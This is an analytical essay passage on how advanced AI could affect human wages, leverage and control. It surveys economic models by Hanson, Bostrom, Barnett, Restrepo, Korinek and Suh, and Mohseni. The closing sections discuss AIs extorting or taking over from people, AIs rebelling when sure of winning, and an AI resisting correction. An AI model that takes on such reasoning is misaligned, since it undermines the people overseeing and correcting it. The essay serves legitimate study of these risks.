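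This argument is reasonable for investors. If managers took 5% of the profits today and AIs took 20% later, the owners of a fast-growing company would still get much richer. But the measure leaves out much of what control means for a society. A shareholder can receive 80% of the profits from a thousand companies without being able to change what those companies together do to the world. Competition among the companies protects the shareholder's income, but it also keeps Critch's boards from slowing down.

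Hanson's forecast of a comfortable retirement also covers a very short time. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he estimated that the em era might last a year or two, "after which something else may happen, I know not what". A typical em would experience that period as one or two thousand years. Humans would be barely older when the next change came and would depend on others to handle it.

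### Bostrom's doubts about digital lives

In his chapter on multipolar scenarios in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a similar economy but focuses more on whether anyone in it would live well. According to *Superintelligence 17*, he argues that if humans, ems or other AIs all receive a share of a common pool of resources when they come into existence, their numbers will probably grow until resources run short, because the kinds that reproduce most will make up more and more of the population.

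Suppose a fund pays out $1 billion a year, enough to give a million minds $1,000 each. If 1,000 digital minds doubled their numbers every month, there would be more than a million after ten months, and each month after that would halve everyone's share. Human populations can also grow to their limits, but they take generations. Settling space would only delay the problem. A reader of *Superintelligence 17* pointed out that the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, so a population that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow it.

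Bostrom's remedy is for parents to provide for their offspring out of their own wealth. A mind that made few copies could then stay rich while others multiplied. This would protect savings, but it would not raise wages, since employers could still hire copies of whichever mind accepted the lowest pay.

Bostrom is also gloomier than Hanson about the humans. In a passage quoted in the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 18*, he writes that most of them might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", surrounded by medicine and technology they cannot afford. The summary says that this is unlikely and that humans would do well if they had some investments, kept most of them and did not multiply too quickly. Hanson agrees, and in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* Caplan sums up Hanson's view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Thomas Malthus thought population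 growth kept wages near subsistence, while the economist Julian Simon thought it made people richer.

Bostrom also has doubts about how the digital minds would fare. They might live much like slaves even if the law called them free, and employers might select them for liking it. Employers might also find it convenient to make a copy for a single task and then switch it off, which would in a sense be killing a person. It is unclear whether minds that worked all the time would be happy. Selection would favour those who enjoyed work, and none of them need ever be ill or injured. But happiness might not make them work any harder, in which case competition would not preserve it.

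Bostrom suggests that in the long run the most productive minds might not be conscious. If they replaced everyone else, the Earth would have an advanced civilisation with nobody to enjoy it, which he calls "a Disneyland with no children" (quoted in Raemon, *Takeoff & Takeover*, 2022).

Hanson replies that poverty need not mean misery. An em on a subsistence wage need not go hungry, feel pain or fall ill, and could spend its leisure in splendid virtual surroundings. He expects most ems to see the end of a temporary copy as something they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. He may be right about ems, which would have human minds and could tell us how they felt. But his reply doesn't address the possibility that selection would eventually produce minds that feel nothing. It is also weaker for AIs not derived from human brains, since we would know much less about what their lives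 were like.

### Protecting AI workers and keeping human control

Harm to AI workers and loss of human control could each occur without the other. Humans could own billions of miserable digital workers and direct everything they did, or have no say in a world where the workers were happy and well paid. If AIs turned out to have no feelings, subsistence wages would not harm them, but fast AIs could still displace human institutions.

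Some measures would help with one problem and worsen the other. Hanson suggested in 1994 that if voters demanded action, governments should tax ems and their copies rather than ban them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. The payments would keep people comfortable without work, but he conceded in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. Giving every AI worker a vote might improve the workers' lives, but it would make humans a tiny minority of the electorate.

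*Superintelligence 17* and *Superintelligence 18* drew several comments on this conflict. One reader proposed treating all the copies of one person as a single citizen, with a fixed number of votes and a guaranteed income. A family of copies would then gain no votes by multiplying and would have to support its new members itself. Other readers asked what would happen to copies who had grown apart from their family and wanted to leave, and how less competitive families would defend their property. The proposer assumed that some authority would have a monopoly on force. A critic answered that this assumption makes almost any set of rules feasible but brings back the singleton.

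The number of AIs also makes the moral question harder. Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could get far more benefit from resources than humans do, partly because there could be so many of them. If that is right, a world that gave equal weight to everyone's welfare might devote most of its resources to AIs, even if humans made all the decisions.

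## What happens to human wages when AI can do every job

In Hanson's economy of copied minds, humans stop working because copies do every job for less than a human needs to live on. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than humans at everything. His view seems to support the premise that others will keep needing human labour, which gives workers leverage however many AIs there are.

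### Smith's argument from scarce computing power

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, relies on comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than anyone else would, even if others do it better. In Smith's example, a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because he cannot make deals while he is typing.

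Smith applies this to AI by supposing that some amount of computing power can run an AI doctor for an hour's appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same computing power could instead run an AI electrical engineer whose work is worth $2,000. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less value, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

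The argument requires a limit on AI that does not apply to people. That limit is computing power, which constrains AI as time constrains the venture capitalist. Readers told Smith that computing would become too cheap for the limit to matter. He replied that more AI would make society richer, that a richer society would want more from AI, and that the value of AI's best uses would therefore keep rising. He added that if output reached $10 million per person, rich people would happily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

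This reply depends on demand for AI's best uses growing as fast as the supply of computing power, which could happen but which comparative advantage does not guarantee. In Smith's own example, engineering firms will pay $2,000 for the computing power that an AI doctor would use for one appointment. At that price no patient will hire the AI, and a human doctor can charge up to $200. But if people built enough computers to meet all the demand for engineering, and the price of the same computing power fell to $5, a patient could buy an appointment worth $1,000 for $5. A human doctor who does a fifth as much good could then charge $1 at most. The doctor might still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but could not make a living from it at that price.

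Smith also makes an exception for anything scarce that AIs and people both need, and energy worries him most. If AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. He mentions two partial precedents. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s.

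He thinks this outcome is unlikely, partly because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so a shortage of chips may limit AI before a shortage of energy does. He also expects governments to tax AI's owners or restrict their use of energy before people starve. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that humans need. His prediction of good jobs therefore depends partly on governments protecting people from AI's owners.

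### Barnett's reply

Matthew Barnett answered arguments of this kind in a January 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI. He accepts that people and AIs would both gain by specialising and trading with each other. But a person can gain from trade and still earn too little to buy food. The essay *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that comparative advantage does not determine how many jobs there will be or who will get most of the gains.

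Barnett's case for low wages uses a standard formula for the output of an economy:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Y is output and A is the level of technology. L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land, or anything else that investment cannot produce more of. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker:

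wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c.

Because a is less than 1, adding workers lowers the wage unless something else grows too. Barnett counts each AGI as an additional worker because it can do any job.

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. AIs join the workforce until there are 1,000 times as many workers as before, and the amount of land stays the same. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage changes by a factor of

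1,000^(−0.4) × 1,000^0.3 = 1,000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.5.

| Growth in labour | Growth in capital | New wage, compared with the old | Improvement in technology that would restore the old wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 50% | 2-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 10-fold | 13% | 8-fold |
| 1,000-fold | none | 6% | 16-fold |

Capital could well grow more slowly than the supply of AI labour. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take much planning and many permits. But AIs could also help to build factories and railways, so Barnett does not expect labour to grow alone.

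Better technology raises the wage directly, since A multiplies everything else. If the changes in the table took 20 years, technology would have to improve by about 3.5% a year to offset the fall in the first row and about 11% a year to offset the fall in the second. Barnett thinks AI might speed up research enough to keep wages from falling for many years. He does not think this can last, because productivity has physical limits. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

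Even when technology restores the wage, workers may be unable to afford land. In the first row of the table, output and the rent on each hectare both grow about 500-fold, while the wage halves. An hour's pay therefore rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Doubling A would restore the wage but also double the rent, so an hour's pay would rent no more land. Barnett imagines AIs pushing up the price of land until people cannot earn enough to eat. New ways of growing food on less land would help, but a general rise in productivity would not be enough.

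Barnett guessed that human wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These guesses do not come from the formula. They allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to deal with people, and a period when nobody trusts AIs to manage things. Barnett is fairly optimistic about people's welfare, because they might live on investments, government payments or charity.

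One critic asked why Barnett treated AI as labour rather than capital. In the same formula, a 1,000-fold increase in capital alone would raise wages about eightfold. Power looms and railways also replaced workers, yet wages rose. The critic expects AI to take over gradually while people move up into management, until humanity acts as a board of directors for the whole economy.

The critic may be right about a long transition, but an AI that can do every job need not make some human work more valuable, as earlier machines did. Looms needed operators and trains needed drivers, so more machines raised the value of that work. Comparing humanity to a board of directors also assumes that humans stay in control. The companies in Critch's Production Web have boards too, but the board members cannot tell what the companies are doing.

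The economist Philip Trammell shows in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that wages could rise or fall. Barnett argues that they eventually fall because more and more workers and machines share a fixed amount of land. Trammell thinks this effect is weak at present, since the owners of natural resources receive a fairly small share of income. If land did not matter and b were 0.4 instead of 0.3, multiplying both labour and capital by 1,000 would leave the wage unchanged.

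Trammell also describes how wages could fall without any crowding. Investors can buy tools for human workers or put their money into production that needs no humans. If production without humans becomes much more profitable, they will stop buying most of the tools, and people will produce less because they have less to work with. Barnett commented that he and Trammell had identified nearly the same conditions for falling wages. He seems to think those conditions are more likely than Trammell does.

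### Restrepo: pay tied to the price of computing

Smith and his readers disagreed about what computing power will be worth once it is abundant. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds a model around this question. He assumes that AI with enough computing power will eventually be able to do all work, including physical and social work, and that the supply of computing power will keep growing.

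Restrepo distinguishes work that must expand if the economy is to keep growing, such as producing energy, from work that need not, such as arts and crafts. In the long run AIs do all the necessary kinds of work, though people may do some of it alongside them. This holds even where comparative advantage might suggest leaving a task to humans. In slides for a talk, Restrepo points out that if AIs made bread and humans made wine, the supply of bread would grow along with computing power while the supply of wine stayed the same. People would soon prefer to have AIs make wine as well.

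If all kinds of work are necessary in this sense, the economy's output eventually becomes

output = v × (Q + H),

where Q is the amount of computing power, H is the amount it would take to reproduce everything that human workers do, and v is the value of one unit. Each worker earns v times the computing power needed to replace that worker. If an hour of an accountant's work would take 50 units and each unit is worth $1, the accountant earns $50 an hour. If computing power then grows 1,000-fold, the accountant still earns $50. People in crafts that AIs never take over earn less than their work would cost to reproduce, since otherwise AIs would take over those crafts too.

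In this model the value of computing power, v, settles at a fixed level above zero, whereas Smith expected it to keep rising and Smith's readers expected it to fall to zero. Wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow. The labour share is H ÷ (Q + H), where H is the amount of work people can do and Q is the amount computers can do. It is a half when the two amounts are equal, 1% when computers can do 99 times as much as people, and eventually close to zero.

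Restrepo also argues that average wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked there as people used to. They would produce output worth their old wages. A competitive economy already arranges work to make total output as large as possible, so these workers must contribute at least that much in the AGI economy. Otherwise, moving them would increase total output.

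This argument covers workers only as a group, and some of them could lose a great deal. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power, so the argument does not show that average wages would stay above those of 2026. It also assumes that people in the zone would need nothing scarce except their own labour. Restrepo concedes that if they needed land or energy, they would have to compete with the AGI economy for it, and the argument would fail. Wages and land rents together would still rise, but the gain could go to landowners rather than to workers who rent.

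Smith, Barnett and Restrepo disagree less than their titles suggest. All three think people might earn a decent wage as long as computing power is the main scarce resource, but see a danger if people and AIs compete for something else, such as land or energy.

### Korinek and Suh: wages that rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study how wages might change on the way to full automation. They divide work into small tasks and assume that machines take over the easiest ones first. They also assume that the tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one cannot make up for a lack of another.

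At first, automation raises wages, because there is plenty of capital for machines to use and people can concentrate on what machines cannot do. As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the few that remain. Eventually an extra worker produces no more value than an extra machine, and wages fall to match the return on a machine.

In one example, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour and its tasks depend strongly on one another. Wages rise to nearly seven times what they would be without automation by the time machines can do about 83% of tasks. They then fall by about 85%, back to where they started, by the time machines can do 91%, even though only humans can do the remaining 9%.

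This example shows how Korinek and Suh can predict a collapse while Restrepo predicts that average wages will stay above their old level. Restrepo compares wages at the end of the process with wages in an economy that has no computers, while Korinek and Suh compare them with wages at their peak. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation at all, but a worker whose pay had just fallen by 85% would probably still feel worse off.

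Korinek and Suh also simulate four possible futures:

| Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|
| A steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as in the past | Keep rising, while output grows about 2% a year |
| Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A sudden burst, followed by slow progress on a long series of harder tasks | Collapse, then recover from about the ninth year |

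In the last case, wages recover because people eventually build enough machines to make human workers scarce again, so a brief wage collapse would not prove that human labour had permanently lost its value.

The results change when Korinek and Suh add other features of the economy. If production also requires a fixed resource, such as minerals, whose owners receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even when automation continues at its past pace. If AI also automates research, wages can rise rapidly along with the rest of the economy. A government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have. Some jobs, such as those of judges and priests, might stay human because people want humans to do them.

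Trammell doubts the estimate of where wages would settle. He argues that it depends on an arbitrary choice about how to extend a formula fitted to today's economy so that it covers one where machines can completely replace people. He says Korinek confirmed that there was no particular justification for the choice. Other choices could make the final wage much higher or lower. The model explains well how wages could rise for a long time and then fall suddenly, but it is weak evidence about how far they would fall.

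### Workers in competing firms

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses a model of competing firms to show that AI can lower pay without putting anyone out of work. A team of people with different skills can outperform an AI that is better than each of them alone. The paper's example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but make everyone else more productive. Firms can run as many copies of an AI as they like at a cost of 1 each, and a person who does not take a job gets the equivalent of 0.25.

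| | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI about as capable as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than anyone at coding and writing, but not at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

All fourteen people have jobs in every row, so employment statistics alone would not show that the coders and writers have lost about 90% of their pay by the last row. They keep working because 0.39 is still better than 0.25.

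People might not accept such low pay if they had a better alternative. In another version, a person without a job gets 1 instead of 0.25. Each AI scores only 4 at coding and writing, while the specialists score 9 in their own fields, but the AIs gradually get better at working together. Once all-AI firms can produce more cheaply than human-staffed firms, the number of employed coders and writers drops from twelve to zero.

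Imas and colleagues also find that one enormous AI firm could take over a large market if AIs worked together so well that adding more always made each one more productive. They think regulation and competition among AI providers would probably prevent this in practice. But pay in the table falls even when many firms compete, because any of them can run another copy of an AI at the same low cost. Competition among AI firms makes software cheaper for customers without keeping up the wages of the people who used to write it.

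### A good wage without leverage

Suppose the optimists are right and human wages stay high. Workers would have enough to live on, but they might no longer be able to influence anyone by refusing to work. One of Trammell's formulas shows how this could happen. Output depends on machines and labour in such a way that machines can produce everything alone, but people still add something:

output = (√machines + √labour)².

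Let the amount of labour stay at 1 while the quantity of machines grows from 1 to 10,000.

| Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output if everyone stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% | 10,000 |

The wage is now about 50 times as high, but workers have lost most of their power to disrupt the economy. A general strike would now cut output by only 2%, down from 75%.

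Workers have even less power in Restrepo's model. If everyone stopped working, output would fall from v × (Q + H) to v × Q, and the difference, v × H, is exactly what the workers would have earned. The owners of computing power would receive v × Q either way, so a strike would cost the strikers all their pay and the owners nothing. Restrepo writes that in the AGI world "we would not be missed", whereas today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

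These formulas describe the long run, after firms have had time to replace people. Until then, a few technicians at a power station could have a lot of leverage, even if most workers had none. But the formulas show that the labour premise combines two claims, that employers will pay for human work and that they depend on it. Employers may be willing to pay for work they don't depend on, but workers have leverage only when employers depend on them.

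A low labour share may also affect politics. A reader of Trammell's essay worried that if owners of capital received nearly all income, they would also gain most of the political power and might cut back the welfare state. Trammell thought full automation could lead to more redistribution. One reason to limit taxes today is that they can discourage productive people from working, and taxing robots would not have that effect. Even without this economic objection, governments would still have to choose to redistribute.

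### The comparison with horses

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them, and the number of horses collapsed. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines likewise make workers more valuable until the machines can do the work without them.

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but this did not keep them in work. According to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, this was because they needed stables in crowded cities and a lot of human time and effort, and people found better uses for the space and labor. Horses had not become too expensive to feed, since food was getting cheaper.

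Comparing human workers to horses is misleading in several ways. People own the land, the companies and the computers, whereas horses owned nothing. Horses' owners decided how many to breed, but nobody decides this for humans. People can also foresee threats, vote, go to court and organise.

Some jobs may also survive because people want to deal with other people. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that we still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Human athletes and musicians may likewise stay in demand without providing enough jobs for everyone else. In his slides, Restrepo argues that even if everyone regarded some form of art as infinitely valuable, it would provide rising wages only for "a select few".

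These differences are good reasons to expect humans to fare better than horses did. But most of them concern property and political rights, so they give little support to the premise that others will keep needing human labour. Being needed is also not enough for control. A city in 1900 depended on its horses, but they had no influence over how people ran it because they could not bargain by collectively refusing to work.

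### Jobs in late 2026

AI has had little effect on overall employment and pay so far, according to an evidence review that Imas and colleagues published at the end of October 2026. Firms that adopt AI seem to move staff out of routine roles without employing fewer people in total. One study found that only 3% to 7% of the time workers saved with chatbots translated into higher pay, though it covered a period before companies began using AI agents.

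The changes are larger than average for people at the start of their careers. In occupations where AI can do much of the work, junior employment has fallen by 7.7% to 19%, mainly because companies are hiring fewer people. Starting wages have dropped by 4.2%. Senior workers' jobs and pay have stayed stable or improved. These figures come from several studies, including one that used American résumés and job advertisements. New companies built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than other companies of the same age, and a smaller share of their staff are junior workers or managers. On freelancing websites, both the number of jobs and total earnings fell after AI arrived.

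Imas and colleagues think junior workers suffer first because their skills are closest to what AI can already do, while experienced workers are better at coordinating with others. This explanation fits the pattern, but companies may also have cut junior hiring for other reasons.

Stable overall employment in 2026 does not settle the dispute about wages. Smith would expect it, but so would Korinek and Suh, because wages in their model can keep rising until shortly before they collapse. If experienced workers' pay fell while output was growing quickly, that would be much better evidence that human labour was losing its value. Even then, the fall might be temporary, as in the simulation where wages recover after about nine years.

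## A bargaining model of humans and AIs: what competition among AIs can and cannot secure

People have leverage over AIs, or the firms that run them, only if they can withhold something or do damage. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the philosopher Aydin Mohseni uses a mathematical model to work out how far such leverage would get them. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Many people hope that humans and AIs will have such a relationship because each will need the other. Mohseni argues that it would last only while people kept enough leverage or the AIs cared enough about them.

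### Better than no deal, but worse than before

Suppose a village draws 100 litres of water a minute from its well. A mining company arrives and wants the same water. If talks fail, the company will pump anyway and leave the village with 40 litres. The company offers 60, and the village accepts. Both sides do better than they would without an agreement, but the village has less water than before the company came.

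A party's disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails, which for the village is 40 litres. Its baseline is what it would have if the two sides had never met, which is 100 litres. Bargaining theory predicts only that each side will get at least its disagreement point. People could therefore make a peaceful agreement with AIs, prefer it to every alternative then open to them, and still be worse off than before AI. AIs could weaken people's position without threatening violence, for example by outbidding them for land and energy.

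In the model, humans and AIs divide one unit of resources. Human welfare is

welfare = 1 − e^(−s × human share),

where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, s is 1 and humans have everything, so their welfare is about 0.63. If AI raises s to 10, people can reach the same welfare with a tenth of the resources, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. The AI's output is

output = capability × (1 − human share)

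if people receive enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they receive less, the AI loses their help and its output is multiplied by its independence, one of the quantities in this table.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability | How much the AI achieves towards its own goal with one unit of resources |
| Independence | The fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people, from 0 to 1 |
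| Alignment | The weight the AI gives to human welfare rather than its own goal, from 0 to 1 |
| Cost of conflict for humans | The fraction of their baseline welfare that people lose if bargaining fails |
| Cost of conflict for the AI | The fraction of its full output that the AI loses if bargaining fails |
| Bargaining power (p) | The AI's other advantages in bargaining, such as patience and speed, from 0 to 1 |

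The two sides settle on the division that maximises

(human gain)^(1 − p) × (AI gain)^p,

where each side measures its gain from its disagreement point. The more bargaining power the AI has, the more its own gain counts.

### What an indifferent AI would pay

An AI with an alignment of 0 gives people resources only in return for something. Suppose it could produce 100 units if it had all the resources and people's help, and 80 units without their help. It would give up as much as a fifth of the resources to keep people working. If s is 10, people need only a tenth, so an agreement could leave both sides better off. But if the AI could produce 95 units alone, it would give up at most a twentieth, half of what people need.

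An AI would also pay to avoid damage. People can therefore stay above their baseline only if

share people need < (1 − independence) + cost of conflict for the AI.

This is Mohseni's central result. When s is 10 and people cannot harm the AI, trade can keep people above their baseline only while the AI's independence is below 0.9. This assumes that sustaining human labour takes no more than a tenth of the resources. If the AI were fully independent but a conflict would destroy 15% of its output, people could still obtain a tenth. Mohseni does not call that mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no humans.

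The condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. An AI ten times as capable as the one in the example would produce 1,000 units with human help and 800 without, so it would still pay up to a fifth of its output for that help. Even a very capable AI would have to pay human technicians if it could not do without them.

The condition shows that a good agreement is possible, but people may not get one. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer just enough to keep people working, or their disagreement point if that was higher. Either could be far below their baseline, even if the AI depended on them completely.

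### What competition among AIs adds

Competition can make up for people's lack of bargaining power. Mohseni considers two or more AIs bidding to partner with the human population, which can work with only one of them. The losers have to produce alone, so each AI raises its bid until winning is no better than losing. At that point the human share equals 1 − independence.

The table applies these results to an example in which human productivity is 10 and keeping people at work takes 1% of resources. People would lose half their baseline welfare if bargaining failed, and they cannot harm the AIs.

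| Independence of the AIs | Human welfare with one AI that has all the bargaining power, compared with before AI | Human welfare with two or more competing AIs, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 157% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 137% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 62% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

In the model, when AIs can do half their work alone, competition among them triples human welfare. This is a strong reason to want rival AIs for as long as they need people. But the benefit shrinks as the AIs become more independent, and it disappears when they no longer need people. Competition can raise what AIs offer for human help only up to what that help is worth to them, so once it is worth nothing, a thousand AIs would offer no more than two would.

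Mohseni notes that AIs run by one developer might bargain as a single party, so there may also be fewer real bidders than it appears.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under some conditions, competition among misaligned AIs can serve a person almost as well as a perfectly aligned AI would. In its example, a doctor can consult several medical AIs, each of which favours a different company's drugs but otherwise aims for the best treatment for patients. None is a reliable adviser, but their biases cancel out when averaged, because each drug has only one manufacturer.

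Suppose the doctor tests all the AIs and then uses the one that helps her most. If even that one gave poor advice, better advice would serve the AIs' goals better on average, since the average of those goals matches what the doctor wants. At least one AI would therefore gain by offering perfect advice and being chosen, so the poor advice could not last. If the match is only approximate, with a weighted average of the AIs' goals always within ε of what the doctor wants, she ends up at most 2ε worse off than with a perfect adviser.

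Collina and colleagues tested whether the flaws of imperfect AIs cancel out in this way. They gave a language model 100 differently worded instructions to rate films as an ordinary viewer would. The best weighted combination of its ratings had about 75% less error than the ratings from the best single instruction, though a simple average had more error than that instruction's ratings. In simulated markets, adding a second AI usually left the user significantly better off.

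The proof assumes that the AIs commit in advance to how they will answer, that the user draws the right conclusions from their answers, and that every user has the same goals. But the doctor's main advantage is that she writes the prescriptions. The AIs compete to advise her because they cannot treat the patient themselves, so in Mohseni's terms they depend on her completely. If they could prescribe without her, their biases would still cancel out on average, but they would have no reason to compete for her approval.

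### Suppliers who can be undercut

The calculation about competing AIs treats humanity as a single seller, but people also compete with one another. Suppose an AI needs technicians, and either of two identical regions could supply all of them. The technicians' help is worth 150 to the AI, and a region without the contract has 50. If one region asks for 120, the other can ask for 110, and they undercut each other until the price reaches 50. Each region then gets only 50, its disagreement point, however badly the AI needs technicians.

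People could avoid this by selling together, as members of a trade union do. The result also depends on one region being able to meet the whole demand. If the AI needed nearly every technician in both regions, neither region would have to accept such a low price. Otherwise, people gain little from being needed as a group, because the AI can replace one of them with another. Similarly, Restrepo's workers earn only what it costs to replace them with computing power.

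People who own something that nobody else can supply are in a much better position. In Mohseni's example, an elite of 5% of the population controls a scarce input, such as computing power. Even if the AI cares about nobody, the elite stays above its baseline until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92. The other 95% stay above their baseline only if alignment is at least 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and at least 0.96 when independence is 0.9.

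These figures depend on the assumption that most people have less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from conflict. Without that difference, most people would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. But the example shows how people could be better off on average than before AI while most were worse off. It is also a reason to be cautious about plans to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres, because such control would preserve leverage for whoever had it and leave everyone else dependent on how that group treated them.

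### How much an independent AI would have to care

If an AI does not need people and they cannot harm it, they stay above their baseline only if it cares about them. Mohseni makes the AI's payoff a weighted average:

payoff = (1 − alignment) × output + alignment × human welfare.

Suppose that capability is 100 and human productivity is 10. Leaving people a tenth of the resources costs the AI 10 units of output and raises human welfare from 0 to 0.63. The AI is willing to do this only if

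alignment × 0.63 > (1 − alignment) × 10,

which requires an alignment above about 0.94. An AI with all the bargaining power would need about 0.96, because it would stop giving once a little more output mattered more to it than a little more human welfare. At a capability of 10,000, the required alignment is above 0.999 in either case.

An alignment of 0.94 depends on the units in which we measure output and welfare, so it does not mean that 94% of the AI's decisions are good. In any fixed units, though, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, provided that the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable when the value the AI gets from extra resources grows without limit compared with the value people would get from them.

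The conclusion depends heavily on this premise. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. About 42% of the combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, and none did when the value did not grow. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the parameters, so they are not probabilities.

In the same test, an agreement could have benefited both sides without any alignment in 62% of the combinations, but people obtained one in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power caused the difference, and this is the part of the problem that competition among AIs could help with.

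### Are humans cheap to satisfy?

Matthew Barnett, who expects wages to fall eventually, is more hopeful about how independent AIs would treat people. In the comments on his essay in favour of legal rights for AIs, *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), he accepts that harming humans would become easier as their labour lost importance, but argues that it would also become "less important". Hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today, so hardly anyone has a reason to attack them.

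People also kill wild animals without hostility, by clearing the forests where they live. Barnett gives three reasons why humans would fare better than the animals. Humans can negotiate and make agreements. AIs may uphold norms that protect less capable minds, because they will one day be less capable than newer AIs themselves. And people may be able to enhance themselves, for example by uploading their minds.

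His comparison is less comforting if we consider land. Farmers and states wanted the territory that hunter-gatherers used, so they took over most of it, whether or not the inhabitants were in their way.

A commenter objected that bargaining with AIs could amount to extortion. If AIs could profit by killing people and taking their property, both sides would prefer a deal in which people gave something up to be spared. As the AIs grew stronger, people's disagreement point would fall and the terms would get worse, until eventually the AIs might offer only a painless death. Barnett doubted that extortion would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth. He expected people to secure at least a comfortable retirement, but acknowledged that he had not fully defended this.

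Mohseni agrees that, with growth, supporting people would take only a small share of resources. If human productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, the required alignment would not approach 1. In the example where it is 0.96, it would stay there if both grew a hundredfold but would rise to 0.9996 if only capability grew. But an AI that did not care about people would still have no reason to give up even that small share.

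Yudkowsky illustrates this in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's light, the same fraction as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. He might pay $77 for a biscuit he badly wanted, but only if nobody else would sell him one for less.

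The argument shows that people are not safe merely because providing for them would take few resources. It is a weaker objection to the hope that AIs will care about people a little. If a more capable AI valued extra resources no more than an AI with a capability of 1 does, the minimum alignment in Mohseni's example would fall from 0.94 to about 0.14.

Mohseni also grants that if an AI could get all it wanted without taking anything from people, they would keep their baseline. Much therefore depends on whether AIs would want what people have. *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a single insatiable goal among many is enough to make an AI want more. Even an AI built only to paint a car red might use extra resources to check that the car was red and to guard it against anyone who might repaint it. This is a good reason to expect an AI could find some use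 for more resources, but it doesn't show how much the AI would risk to get them.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. At the level of risk aversion Forethought uses as an example, a promise of $394, or about 10 cents a day, would be enough to make it cooperate. At the same odds, an AI that valued every dollar equally would have to be promised about 98% of the universe. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly recommends giving AIs harmless things they want, so that they have less reason to become adversaries.

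With payments of this kind, people can achieve a lot with a little leverage, but they still need some. The cautious AI cooperates because its rebellion might fail. If it were 99.9% sure of winning, it would rebel unless it was even surer that people would pay.

A comfortable retirement could also leave people without any control. In the main version of Mohseni's model, people are better off if they have enough resources, whether or not they have any say. Another version lets them value the ability to correct the AI. An AI with modest needs might gladly feed everyone but resist correction, because correction would stop it from pursuing its goal. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, and no amount of comfort can make up for losing all control, people are above their baseline only if

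alignment ≥ r × g ÷ (r × g + c).

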